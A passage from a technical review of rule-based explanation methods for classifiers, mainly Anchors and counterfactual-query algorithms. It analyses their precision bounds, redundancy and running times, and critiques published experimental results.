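| Added condition | Samples refused | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| accounts at least 4 | 62 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| age at most 50 | 48 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| debt at least 10,000 | 29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The bounds come from a formula that Kaufmann, in *The information complexity of best-arm identification*, gives for a closely related algorithm. If a share m of a candidate's N samples were refused, the upper bound is the largest x for which

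m ln(m/x) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − x)) ≤ ln(t)/N,

where t is the total number of samples, here 300. The lower bound is the smallest such x. The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the algorithm's name, which measures how poorly a true precision of x would fit the observed share. In KL-LUCB the width of the bounds also depends on δ.

KL-LUCB compares the lower bound of the leading candidate with the highest upper bound among the others. Here the accounts condition is the leader, with a lower bound of 0.45, and the age condition has the highest upper bound among the others, 0.65. The gap of about 0.2 exceeds the tolerance ε, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.1, so the algorithm draws one more sample for each of the two and updates their bounds. The debt condition gets no more samples as long as its upper bound stays below that of the age condition.

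Suppose the classifier has refused 198 of the 330 samples drawn for the leading candidate and 165 of the 330 drawn for its rival. The leader's lower bound is 0.500 and the rival's upper bound is 0.599. The gap is below 0.1, so the round ends and the accounts condition is added to the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best.

In the next round, adding the age condition gives the customer's smallest rule, and every sample that satisfies it is refused. Anchors then keeps sampling until the lower bound on the rule's precision exceeds 0.95. For a rule tested alone, 59 refusals in a row would be enough for 95% confidence, because a rule with a precision below 95% would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The bandit bounds require somewhat more samples because they must hold for several candidates at once.

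### What random sampling misses

The same short run of samples would also approve many false rules. If a share p of the inputs that satisfy a rule are exceptions, s independent draws miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^s. For 1,000 draws, the results are:

| Share of exceptions | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

If each draw has probability p of being an exception to the rule, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 30,000 draws when one covered input in 10,000 is an exception. Sampling cannot establish that a rule's precision is exactly 100%, because the lower bound on precision approaches 1 but never reaches it. Sampling also never finds exceptions that have zero probability under the sampling distribution D.

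Anchors does well by its own standard. Ribeiro and colleagues found average precisions between 93% and 99.7% on held-out data from three datasets, with three classifiers each. But if a rule with 99.9% precision applies to a million people, a bank's classifier will contradict it for about a thousand of them.

A counterfactual query searches directly for an exception to the rule. It can use the classifier's scores to move towards the other prediction, which random sampling does not do. Each check takes more classifier calls, and Geng and colleagues report that their two query-based algorithms call the classifier far more often than Anchors does. But if each random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exception, 43,000 draws, about as many as the candidates that GeCo considered per Yelp explanation, would still find none 96% of the time. The query is therefore most useful when exceptions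 are very rare but the scores can guide the search to them.

If a heuristic query finds no exception to a rule, there is no stated probability that it missed one. Random sampling does give a probability of error, but only for the claim that exceptions are rare.

Anchors missed an exception in the nine-row table with features A to E. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues trained a random forest on the table and ran Anchors on row 9 with a sample size of 100. Anchors returned the rule {A, B, E}, which covers three rows of the table and is correct for two of them. The forest gives the third, row 3, the other prediction. Adding C would exclude row 3 and give one of the two irreducible data-consistent rules.

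### Why rules contain redundant conditions

Geng and colleagues found that rules from Anchors usually had three or four redundant conditions, which they attribute to the bandit approach. Much of this redundancy arises because a condition that raises precision early in the search can become unnecessary once others are added, and Anchors never removes it.

The A-to-E table shows how this happens if its nine rows are the samples and the required precision is 100%. Of the five single conditions, E has the highest precision, at three out of six, so the simple version of the search chooses it first. Adding A raises precision to three out of five. Adding B, C or D then raises it to two out of three. If the search picks D, adding C completes the rule {A, C, D, E}. But {A, C, D} is already enough, so E is redundant even though it had the highest precision at the start.

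The beam search would avoid this mistake here because five features form only ten pairs, and it can keep them all. With 34 features, it keeps only ten of the 561 pairs.

The tolerance ε can also lead KL-LUCB to add irrelevant conditions. Suppose a rule has a precision of 92% and one more condition would raise it to 100%. An irrelevant condition leaves the precision at 92%, which is within 0.1 of the best, so KL-LUCB may choose it without violating its guarantee. Conditions taken from a counterfactual's dual don't have this problem, because each excludes an exception.

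Predictions close to the classifier's decision boundary also need long rules, because they are easily reversed. In one example from the 2018 paper, a model gives a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his data reverses the prediction. The anchor has conditions on nine of the 12 features and covers few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a weight for each feature may be more helpful in such cases.

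### Different runs, different rules

Because the samples are random, the same instance can get different rules in different runs. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) proposes an alternative to Anchors. It reports that on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, Anchors gave an average of seven different rules for the same instance, though with a very large spread. With small random changes to the instance that left its prediction unchanged, the average rose to ten, compared with 1.5 for the alternative method.

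Some of this variation is between correct rules. The refused customer has two irreducible rules, so a program could return a different one each time and be right both times. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that many rules can qualify when a prediction is easy, and that the standard code then picks one at random. But a customer who asked twice and got different reasons could still suspect that the bank had made them up.

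Rules for different predictions can also overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely. If it happens, they suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

### How the settings change the rule

A rule's precision depends on who is in the data. For the bank, the rule "income at most 500, accounts at least 4" has a precision of 60% if 60% of applicants are aged 50 or under. At a branch where 96% are 50 or under, its precision is 96%. Anchors could then accept the rule without an age condition, even though the same classifier refuses none of the older applicants the rule covers.

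For text, the default settings can produce a rule that omits a word the prediction depends on. Lopardo and colleagues showed in 2022 that the released code does not follow the paper's sampling method. The code replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless placeholder, independently with probability ½. If a word occurs five times, all five copies disappear in only one sample out of 32. Suppose a classifier rates a review as positive only if it contains both "great" and "food", and the review has "great" five times and "food" once. The rule {food} then has a precision of 97%, so it qualifies without "great", and the explanation doesn't show that "great" is also necessary.

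Numerical features have to be divided into intervals before the search starts, which gives conditions such as "age above 28 and at most 37". The Alan Turing Institute warns in an online guide to Anchors that this can create arbitrary thresholds and lose information. If the bank's incomes fall into the intervals 0 to 400 and 400 to 800, the customer's income of 500 gives the condition "income above 400 and at most 800", and no rule can express the bank's limit of 500.

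Intervals also weaken the method's guarantee of finding a rule. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the search must end because a rule that matches the instance exactly is always an anchor. But if conditions are intervals, even the longest rule covers other people whose values fall in the same intervals, and some of them may get a different prediction. The institute's guide accordingly warns that the search can fail to find a suitable rule when the precision requirements are strict.

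One way to choose better intervals is to learn the smallest number needed to separate instances of different classes, as in a 2020 modification by Delaunay and colleagues that Lopardo and colleagues cite.

### Theoretical results for simple classifiers

*A Sea of Words* analyzes an idealized version of Anchors for text, which examines every possible set of words instead of using beam search. It picks the shortest set that reaches the precision threshold and breaks ties by choosing the one with the highest precision. If the classifier ignores a word, this version never includes it, because dropping the word would shorten the rule without changing its precision. The proof depends on the exhaustive search, so rules found by beam search may still include irrelevant words.

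Lopardo and colleagues also studied linear classifiers, which multiply each word's weight by a factor that is larger for words that are rare in the training texts, add up the results, and compare the total with a threshold. Under mild assumptions, the idealized version includes only words that count towards the prediction, starting with those that contribute most. In experiments with neural networks, the chosen words were those to which the network's output was most sensitive, after the same adjustment for rarity.

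### When an anchor is informative

The results for simple classifiers do not carry over to complex ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) examines whether an explanation lets a user rule out any behaviour that the prediction alone does not. It defines an explanation as informative if, for some random samples of inputs, the explanation excludes at least one pattern of predictions that was possible without it.

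They proved three results about anchors for decision trees with numerical features:

- If the tree can have any depth, an anchor with a precision above 0 but below 1 is uninformative.
- If the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, anchors are informative.
- If the precision is exactly 1, anchors are informative whatever the depth.

The first result holds even for an anchor with a precision of 95%, because a deep enough tree can put each of any 1,000 inputs that satisfy the rule in its own tiny region and give it any prediction. The tree's predictions for other inputs can still bring the precision to 95%, so the anchor would be correct even if all 1,000 inputs got the opposite prediction. A tree with a depth of at most 10 has much less freedom because it has no more than 1,024 regions. With a precision of 1, the user knows the prediction throughout a whole region. Günther and colleagues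 proved that any finite number of anchors with precision below 1 is still uninformative for deep trees, as long as the anchors do not overlap.

This definition of "informative" is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. If new inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution, about 95% of those that satisfy the rule will get the explained prediction. This is useful to know about a typical case, though not about any particular applicant. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future work.

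The theorem supports searching for globally consistent rules, which have a precision of 1 under any distribution, but not using counterfactuals themselves as explanations. In the same framework, a single counterfactual is also uninformative for deep trees unless the user knows that no closer one exists.

### Faster versions of Anchors

Sampling takes a long time when the classifier is slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for the language model Llama 3 8B on short film reviews. Their program stores a rule from early in each search, when the rule's precision has reached only about 80%. For a similar new input, it replaces the stored rule's conditions with the closest matches in that input, then continues the usual search. For example, if a stored rule for a positive review contains "best", the new search might start with a rule containing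 "nice".

This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. For the other models, which are faster to run, explanations took about half as long as before. The average rule for Llama grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, because some borrowed conditions fit the new input poorly and the search had to add others.

Precision stayed nearly the same, but Yu and colleagues give δ as 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the original paper. By the formula above, this requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold.

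Other researchers have expanded the kinds of conditions that rules can contain. Yu and colleagues list versions of Anchors that handle inputs that change over time, and versions that use concepts people can recognize instead of raw features.

### LORE and methods that return weights

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti et al., 2018) introduced LORE, which generates a neighbourhood of inputs around the explained instance, runs the classifier on them and fits a decision tree to the results. The explanation is the list of conditions that the instance satisfies on its path through the tree. LORE also takes counterfactual rules from the tree, using paths that lead to a different prediction and require few changes to the instance.

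For the refused customer, the tree might first separate applicants with at least four accounts from the rest, then split that group at an income of 550. Her rule would be "accounts at least 4 and income at most 550". The tree would also give two counterfactual rules, "accounts at most 3" and "accounts at least 4 and income above 550".

Each of these describes the tree, which only approximates the classifier. The bank would still refuse the customer if she raised her income to 600, because of her debt. One call to the classifier would reveal this mistake. Her own rule is also false, since it covers a 51-year-old whom the bank approves, but finding that exception takes a search. Unlike the query-based algorithms, LORE does not use its counterfactuals to correct the rule. *ReasonX* (2026) describes another program that takes rules from a surrogate tree. The program may return no rule if the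 tree does not classify the instance with enough confidence.

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on perturbed copies of the instance and returns a weight for each feature. SHAP also returns weights, based on how much the classifier's average output changes when a feature's value is fixed.

Readers cannot tell from LIME's weights which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation. They also predicted less often with anchors, for 25% to 43% of cases instead of 54% to 89%.

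Explainers can also build rules from weights. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) convert weights from LIME and SHAP into conditions that require a signal to stay within a certain range at certain times. They do this because searching for rules directly becomes too slow for long recordings.

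## What did the first experiments find about quality and running time?

Geng and colleagues ran the first experiments on query-based rules. They compared GeneticRule, GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF with Anchors and with MinSetCover, Rudin and Shaposhnik's integer program for finding a smallest data-consistent rule. The experiments tested whether the algorithms recover a correct rule known in advance, whether rules for trained classifiers are globally consistent, and how the five programs compare in quality and speed. They also measured how much the counterfactual queries contribute.

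### Datasets, classifiers and settings

The study used four datasets, with one trained classifier for each:

| | Credit | Adult | Fico | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | credit-card default | income above $50,000 | credit risk | review rating |
| Instances | 30,000 | 45,000 | 10,500 | 22.4 million |
| Features | 14 | 12 | 23 | 34 |
| Classifier | decision tree | decision tree | neural network, 2 layers | neural network, 10 layers |
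| Explained instances | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Geng and colleagues ran all five programs on each instance they explained and kept the top-ranked rule from each program. They explained 10,000 instances, almost all of the Fico data, even though they define rules only for bad outcomes. Either the network predicts a bad outcome for nearly everyone, or the experiment also explained good outcomes or repeated some instances.

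For Yelp, the experiments used a population of 20 rules instead of 50 and 5,000 random test instances instead of 1,000. With the smaller population, a round of crossover and mutation creates at most 440 candidates instead of 2,600. This saves a lot of time because scoring a candidate involves counting its exceptions among 22.4 million rows.

The experiments use decision trees for the two datasets with the fewest features and neural networks for the other two, Fico and Yelp. The results therefore cannot show whether the type of classifier or the number of features makes the algorithms do worse on Fico and Yelp. Training a neural network on Credit or a decision tree on Fico would have separated the two effects.

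Geng and colleagues replaced the categories in the Credit and Yelp data with integers, which lets the algorithms use thresholds on them but makes some conditions hard to read. If the codes 1, 2 and 3 stand for married, single and other, "code at most 2" means "married or single". With a different numbering, the same threshold could group different categories.

### Classifiers that are themselves rules

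For a trained classifier, nobody knows the correct rules in advance. Geng and colleagues therefore also generated 1,000 artificial classifiers for the Credit data, each a rule with two, four, six or eight conditions. They stopped at eight because they expect a typical user to find rules with ten or more conditions hard to interpret. An explainer succeeds if it returns exactly the classifier's conditions. A rule that leaves any of them out is false, and a rule that includes them all but adds others is consistent but redundant.

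GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF returned the exact rule every time for all four classifier lengths. GeneticRule, which makes no queries, also returned the exact rule every time for the shorter classifiers, but 11% of its rules were false when the classifier had eight conditions.

Anchors and MinSetCover did much worse. When the classifier had two conditions, 61.7% of the rules from Anchors and 44.6% of those from MinSetCover were consistent. With six conditions, the figures fell to 7.8% and 1.3%. Most of the rules from Anchors also had redundant conditions. MinSetCover's rules had no redundant conditions, but they often had fewer conditions than the classifier.

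MinSetCover can go wrong here because a few narrow conditions may match almost no customers in the table. Suppose a customer has unusual values for three features, so that each of the three matching conditions is true of only 3% of customers. If the features are independent, all three are true of 0.0027% of customers, or less than one row in 30,000. A rule with these conditions is likely to have no recorded exceptions, whatever the classifier does. If the classifier has six conditions, this false rule is also shorter than the true one, so MinSetCover picks it over the true one.

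The query-based algorithms scored perfectly, but this kind of classifier is the easiest case for them. It gives the bad outcome only when all its conditions hold, so breaking any one changes the prediction. Every minimal dual therefore has a single member, and the explained instance has only one irreducible rule. GeCo, the search program that answers the queries, starts with instances that differ from the explained one in a single feature, which is enough here. The algorithms never have to choose between branches, whereas they do for the refused customer, whose income and debt conditions are alternatives.

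### Rules for trained classifiers

To judge a rule for a trained classifier, Geng and colleagues first looked for exceptions in the data and then ran GeCo with the rule as a constraint. If GeCo found no counterfactual, they counted the rule as globally consistent. The table gives the share of rules that failed for the two query-based algorithms:

| | Credit | Adult | Fico | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
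| GeneticRuleCF | 0% | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| GreedyRuleCF | 0% | 0% | 1% | 23% |

The other programs produced rules that were not globally consistent far more often. On Adult, these made up about 87.0% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of those from MinSetCover. On Credit, they made up 37.6% of the rules from GeneticRule.

The GeneticRule figure is the best evidence that counterfactual queries improve the rules, because the queries are the main difference between GeneticRule and GeneticRuleCF. GeneticRule had checked its rules against 30,000 recorded instances and 1,000 random ones, but GeCo still found exceptions to more than a third of those rules.

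The algorithms also differed in how many redundant conditions their rules contained. Rules from GeneticRule usually had one or two, compared with three or four for Anchors. Rules from GeneticRuleCF had none after the removal stage, but they were often one or two conditions longer than the smallest rule. Geng and colleagues report that GreedyRuleCF always found a smallest rule on their datasets when GeCo was stable. This is not guaranteed in general, since the greedy method keeps a redundant condition in the example described earlier, which Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues later gave.

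Checking whether a rule is the smallest takes much more work than checking whether it is consistent. Geng and colleagues describe going through all possible rules in order of length until they reached a consistent one. The 28 possible conditions for Credit give about 24,000 rules of up to four conditions. Running GeCo on all of these rules would take more than half an hour for one instance, and the researchers had 10,000 instances. The recorded data can refute many of the candidates first, but the paper does not explain how they kept the remaining work manageable.

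On Yelp, the two query-based algorithms differ by seven rules out of 100, which could be due to chance. The difference of about 800 rules out of 10,000 on Fico needs an explanation, especially because it is in the opposite direction. GreedyRuleCF makes more queries about false rules, so it has more opportunities to accept one by mistake, yet it did so less often on Fico. This may be because GeneticRuleCF mostly queries rules that have already passed the checks on recorded and random instances. Any exceptions to those rules are rare, and GeCo is most likely to miss rare exceptions. Geng and colleagues attribute both algorithms' failures to GeCo's instability but don't explain the difference.

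### Claims that go further than the results

In their introduction, Geng and colleagues write that GeneticRuleCF "always generates globally consistent rules" and that GreedyRuleCF generates only globally consistent rules with no redundant conditions. In the conclusion, they say the experiments prove that the rules are globally consistent. These statements match the results for Credit, Adult and the artificial classifiers, but not those for Fico and Yelp, where between 1% and 23% of the rules were false.

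The introduction also reports that 12.4% of GeneticRuleCF's rules have redundant conditions, but the results section reports no redundancy for Credit and Adult. The 12.4% may come from runs without the removal stage, or it may count rules that are irreducible but not the smallest.

The claims hold only if the underlying search is stable. Geng and colleagues state in the results section that the rules are always consistent under this condition. The search was not stable for the two neural networks, and high-stakes decisions are often made by models at least as complex.

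### GeCo as both builder and judge

A query-based algorithm returns a rule only after GeCo has failed to find a counterfactual to it. When the evaluation then rejects the rule, GeCo has usually found a counterfactual that it missed the first time, which can happen because its search is random. The failure rates for GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF therefore measure how often two runs of the same search give different results.

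The true share of false rules could be much higher. Suppose that after GeCo misses the exceptions to a false rule once, it misses them again half the time. The evaluation would then catch only half of the false rules, and the 23% measured for GreedyRuleCF on Yelp would mean that 46% were false.

The test is harder for rules from Anchors and MinSetCover because GeCo has not screened them beforehand, so they may have exceptions that GeCo finds easily. The false rules that remain after a query-based search are the ones whose exceptions GeCo tends to miss. The comparison therefore favours the query-based algorithms, although this cannot account for most of the gap on Adult. Each failure of Anchors or MinSetCover is shown by an instance that satisfies the rule but gets the other prediction, so 87.0% and 97.4% are minimum failure rates.

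There are good reasons to believe the perfect scores for Credit and Adult. If 1% of the 10,000 rules for a dataset had been false and the second run had caught half of them, the evaluation would have found about 50 failures, but it found none. GeCo searches only recorded values, but with these two classifiers every false rule still has an exception among those values, provided GeCo's table includes the data that trained the trees. Every leaf of such a tree contains at least one training instance, and a rule's thresholds are the values of a recorded instance. So if any instance in a leaf is an exception to the rule, there is also an exception that uses only recorded values.

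GeCo could still have missed some exceptions every time, such as those that need several changes at once when no single change improves the classifier's score. For decision trees, Geng and colleagues could have used the exact check, which is fast, to find out whether any exceptions were missed. The algorithms would still have treated the classifier as a black box, since only the evaluation would have used its internal structure. For the networks, a complete verifier could have checked at least a sample of the rules, though far more slowly.

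### Different aims, one standard

Anchors searches for rules with high precision, and MinSetCover searches for rules with no recorded exceptions. The evaluation scores both on global consistency, which neither method guarantees. An Anchors rule with 99.9% precision therefore counts as a failure, just like one with 50% precision. Geng and colleagues don't report the precision of the failed rules, so their results show that the two methods rarely produce exact rules, but not how much the inexact ones would mislead a customer.

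The settings for Anchors are also unclear. Geng and colleagues describe a test that accepts a rule if all of a fixed number of sampled instances get the bad outcome, instead of the usual confidence bound on precision. They do not say how many instances were sampled. A larger sample would have made Anchors slower but would probably have reduced its failures, so the 87.0% figure reflects one choice of settings.

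Some of the exceptions may also describe people who could not exist. Unless an analyst had grouped age with education, GeCo might refute a rule for the Adult dataset with a 17-year-old who has a doctorate. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to represent the dependencies between features, and they do not report how many of the exceptions were realistic.

The comparison is still useful because a bank that tells a customer "everyone with these features is refused" is claiming that its rule is globally consistent, and the experiments show that rules from Anchors and MinSetCover seldom are. Testing a weaker claim, such as "nearly everyone" or "everyone so far", would require a different evaluation.

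### How running time grows

For the artificial classifiers, all three new algorithms were usually faster than Anchors and MinSetCover. The first two columns of figures below are for classifiers with eight conditions. The last column shows how much running time increased when the number of conditions rose from two to six.

| Algorithm | Speed compared with Anchors | Speed compared with MinSetCover | Increase in time |
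|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticRule | about 5 times | about 1.8 times | over 3 times |
| GeneticRuleCF | about 3.9 times | about 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| GreedyRuleCF | about 5 times | about 1.8 times | 1.7 times |

GreedyRuleCF slows down the least as rules get longer because one query can reveal several necessary conditions at once. It took almost the same time for classifiers with four conditions as for those with six.

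With the trained classifiers, how the programs ranked by speed depended on the dataset. On Credit, all five took a similar time, with GeneticRule the fastest and MinSetCover the slowest. On Adult, GeneticRule was more than six times as fast as Anchors and MinSetCover, and GreedyRuleCF was more than twice as fast as those two.

Much of the difference on Adult comes from how the study encoded the data. Geng and colleagues used one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature such as occupation with a separate yes-or-no column for each possible occupation. Schleich and colleagues, who developed GeCo, count 42 columns after this encoding, up from 12 original features. Anchors and MinSetCover treated every column as a feature, so MinSetCover had 84 possible conditions to choose from instead of 24. The new algorithms grouped the columns that belong together and treated each group as one feature. This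 is an advantage when the data arrive in this form, but running every program on the original 12 features would show how much of the speed comes from the search itself.

One-hot encoding would have had a much larger effect on Yelp, where it produces 764 columns from 34 features. The integer codes avoided this.

The number of rows matters most for MinSetCover, which compares the explained instance with every recorded instance that has the other prediction. Yelp has 68 possible conditions and 22.4 million rows, so MinSetCover's matrix could have up to 1.5 billion entries.

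The query-based algorithms, particularly GreedyRuleCF, took much longer on Fico and Yelp than on the other datasets. Geng and colleagues give two reasons. These algorithms continue until GeCo finds no counterfactual, whereas the others may stop early with a false rule. The query-based algorithms also call the classifier far more often, so a slow classifier increases their running time more.

In the published abstract, Geng and colleagues claim "the same or better performance" compared with Anchors and MinSetCover. This fairly describes the results on Credit, Adult and the artificial classifiers. For the harder datasets, they make the claim only for GeneticRuleCF, whose running times they call at least comparable. They recommend GeneticRuleCF over GreedyRuleCF when the classifier is complex and the dataset is large.

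Geng and colleagues measured all running times on one quad-core Mac with 16 GB of memory. They wrote their own algorithms in Julia, a language designed for fast numerical work. If they ran the released version of Anchors, which is in Python, the difference in language may account for some of its fivefold disadvantage in running time.

### What one query costs

The time a query-based algorithm needs for one explanation is roughly

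number of queries × candidates tested per query × time per candidate.

The study measured the speed of each classifier and the average time of one GeCo run:

| | Credit | Adult | Fico | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds for 10,000 predictions | 0.0041 | 0.0079 | 0.1079 | 0.0208 |
| Seconds for one GeCo run | 0.0854 | 0.1294 | 1.9050 | 2.0793 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the slow runs on Fico to its classifier. Fico's classifier is about 26 times slower than Credit's, and GeCo takes about 22 times as long on Fico as on Credit. Yelp does not fit this explanation, because its ten-layer classifier is five times faster than Fico's but a GeCo run takes slightly longer.

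The number of candidates per run accounts for part of the difference. In their own tests of GeCo with tree-based classifiers, Schleich and colleagues counted an average of 18,100 candidates for Credit, 15,300 for Adult and 42,900 for Yelp. Dividing the GeCo times by these counts gives about 5 microseconds per candidate for Credit, 8 for Adult and 48 for Yelp. The classifiers take only 0.4, 0.8 and 2 microseconds per prediction, respectively.

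By this estimate, prediction takes less than a tenth of GeCo's running time, and GeCo spends the rest creating, storing and ranking candidates. The estimate is rough, because the counts come from different classifiers and because predicting 10,000 instances in one batch is more efficient than predicting many small groups. Still, a faster classifier alone would probably not make the queries fast. On Fico, GeCo would have to test about 177,000 candidates per run, four times as many as on Yelp, for prediction at the measured speed to take the whole 1.9 seconds.

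Counterfactual queries take most of the running time. Geng and colleagues timed the parts of GeneticRuleCF on 100 instances from each dataset, or 20 for Yelp. The two stages that run GeCo, which build candidates from counterfactuals and remove redundant conditions, took longer than crossover, mutation and scoring combined. GreedyRuleCF spends almost all its time in GeCo because it has no other way to extend or check a rule. A faster search program would therefore speed up GreedyRuleCF almost in proportion and GeneticRuleCF somewhat less.

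### Why GreedyRuleCF makes more queries

On Credit and Adult, the two algorithms ran GeCo about equally often. GreedyRuleCF ran it 6 times as often as GeneticRuleCF on Fico and 35 times as often on Yelp.

GreedyRuleCF queries every candidate it takes from its queue, starting with the shortest. If the valid rules are long, it has to reject many shorter candidates first. Suppose each query on Yelp produces four extensions, each with one more condition, and the smallest valid rule has five conditions. The algorithm queries 1 candidate with no conditions, 4 with one and 16 with two. The queue holds only 20 candidates, so it then queries 20 with three conditions and 20 with four. It therefore runs 61 queries, which take GeCo more than two minutes, before it tests its first rule with five conditions.

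GeneticRuleCF can reach longer rules without a query because mutation and crossover create most of its candidates. In many rounds it builds no candidates from counterfactuals. It also discards many false rules by checking them against recorded and random instances. On a small dataset, these checks take less time than a GeCo run.

The queries also reduced the number of candidate rules each algorithm examined on Credit and Adult, by directing the search towards conditions that exclude known exceptions. On Fico and Yelp, they increased the number, because GeCo kept finding exceptions to rules that GeneticRule would have accepted.

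If GeneticRuleCF made 10 queries for a Yelp explanation and GreedyRuleCF made 350, GeCo alone would take about 21 seconds for GeneticRuleCF and 12 minutes for GreedyRuleCF. GreedyRuleCF is slower but usually gives a shorter rule. On Yelp, though, 23 of its 100 rules were false, so the extra queries did not make its rules more reliable. The 35-fold difference in queries is uncertain because it comes from only 20 instances.

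## Do the findings hold on more datasets and against newer algorithms?

Geng and colleagues tested their algorithms on four datasets with one trained classifier each. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues' 2026 comparison used 35 datasets and added two newer algorithms, FastAXp and their own CovAXp. Anchors again returned many rules with exceptions. But GreedyCF, which they named after Geng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm GreedyRuleCF, returned the longest rules on average and was far slower than the other table-based methods. GreedyCF differs from GreedyRuleCF in several ways, and the comparison looked for exceptions only among recorded rows.

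### Design

The datasets come from two public collections and have 5 to 1,617 features and 116 to 204,703 instances. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues trained a random forest on each and chose ten instances at random to explain, 350 in total. The table-based methods used up to 10,000 rows of the training data. Anchors generated its own samples, with the sample size set to 10,000 and all other settings at their defaults. Each explanation had a limit of 600 seconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

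The researchers divided numerical features into intervals the same way Anchors does and treated two values as different if they fell into different intervals. A condition therefore requires a feature's value to lie in the same interval as the explained instance's value. Geng and colleagues count "at least" and "at most" as separate conditions, so rule lengths in the two studies are not directly comparable.

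Anchors and GreedyCF sometimes ran out of time or memory, which left 322 instances for scoring. Anchors failed on all ten instances of one dataset, so some results cover only 34 datasets.

### Results

In the table, "other-class rows" are recorded rows whose prediction differs from the one being explained, and "same-class rows" are those with the same prediction. Like MinSetCover in the 2022 study, MinAXp finds a smallest data-consistent rule, but it uses a SAT solver instead of an integer program.

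| | Anchors | GreedyCF | MinAXp | FastAXp | CovAXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean conditions | 4.16 | 4.54 | 2.36 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Most conditions | 54 | 33 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Mean seconds | 62.0 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Longest time in seconds | 600 | 600 | 216 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Other-class rows excluded | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same-class rows covered | 26% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 13% |
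| Precision | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Anchors did not exclude all rows of other classes for 256 instances, and for 80 of these instances it excluded less than 96% of such rows. Its mean precision was still above its default target of 95%, although Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues measured precision on recorded rows rather than on the perturbed inputs that Anchors uses. The 2022 study counted inexact rules but did not report their precision. On these datasets, at least, the rules from Anchors were usually inexact but had few exceptions.

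Anchors can cover more rows because its rules tolerate exceptions. They covered 26% of the same-class rows, at least twice the share for any other method. They averaged 4.16 conditions, partly because a few rules were very long. On ten of the 34 datasets, Anchors' rules were shorter on average than the smallest rules consistent with the data, which is possible only because they also cover some rows from other classes.

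The table-based methods could probably cover more rows than they did here. MinAXp returns any smallest rule, whereas Rudin and Shaposhnik's second program looks for one with large support, but the comparison left it out. CovAXp gives some weight to features that same-class rows share, and its rules covered more of those rows than MinAXp's did, even though they were slightly longer.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also report accuracy as a measure of fidelity to the model. They treat each rule as a classifier that predicts the explained class for the rows it covers and another class for the rest. By this measure, Anchors scored 50% and the others between 41% and 46%. But a rule with no conditions would have scored about 62%, because it covers every row and about 62% of rows are in the explained class. This share follows from MinAXp's results, since its only errors are the 90% of same-class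 rows that it leaves out, and these make up 56% of all rows. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for local rules, which are not meant to cover every input with the explained prediction.

### The cost of finding a smallest rule

Finding a smallest rule is NP-hard, but MinAXp took 1.36 seconds on average. Without the slowest run, which took 216 seconds, the average would be about 0.7 seconds. The limit of 10,000 rows helped keep the problems manageable. On much larger tables, just preparing the input can take hours, as Marques-Silva and colleagues found when they computed all the minimal rows.

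CovAXp returned a longer rule than MinAXp for 36 of the 350 instances, and its rules were about 5% longer on average. The paper's conclusion gives the difference in length as 10%, but that is the share of instances with a longer rule. CovAXp saves 1.25 seconds per customer, which hardly matters for one customer, but for 10,000 it would take about 18 minutes and MinAXp almost four hours.

The averages for the two slowest methods need more caution. A few runs near the time limit account for most of GreedyCF's average of 19.6 seconds. For example, nine runs of 600 seconds and 313 runs averaging three seconds would produce this mean and almost exactly the published standard deviation of 99.84 seconds.

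The published figures for Anchors are inconsistent. If times lie between 0 and 600 seconds and average 62, their standard deviation cannot exceed 183 seconds, but the paper reports 207. Koriche and colleagues measured less than one second per rule for Anchors on 25 other datasets, with neural networks and yes-or-no features. The 62-second average is therefore not good evidence of how long Anchors usually takes.

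### Allowing some exceptions

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also ran CovAXp with each rule required to exclude at least 96% of the other-class rows, the average for Anchors. These rules were shorter than those from Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets, and shorter than the smallest data-consistent rules on 28. Anchors does not guarantee that each rule meets the 96% minimum.

Two rules that exclude the same share of other-class rows can still differ in precision. Suppose a table has 6,200 same-class rows and 3,800 other-class rows, and two rules each cover 4% of the other-class rows, or 152 rows. If one rule covers 26% of the same-class rows and the other covers 13%, their precisions are 91% and 84%. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues do not report precision or coverage for the relaxed version of CovAXp, so its rules may be shorter than those from Anchors but less precise. Setting both programs to the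 same precision would give a better comparison of length.

### GreedyCF and the 2022 algorithm

Both algorithms extend a rule with hitting sets for a few counterfactuals at a time, but the two papers describe different searches:

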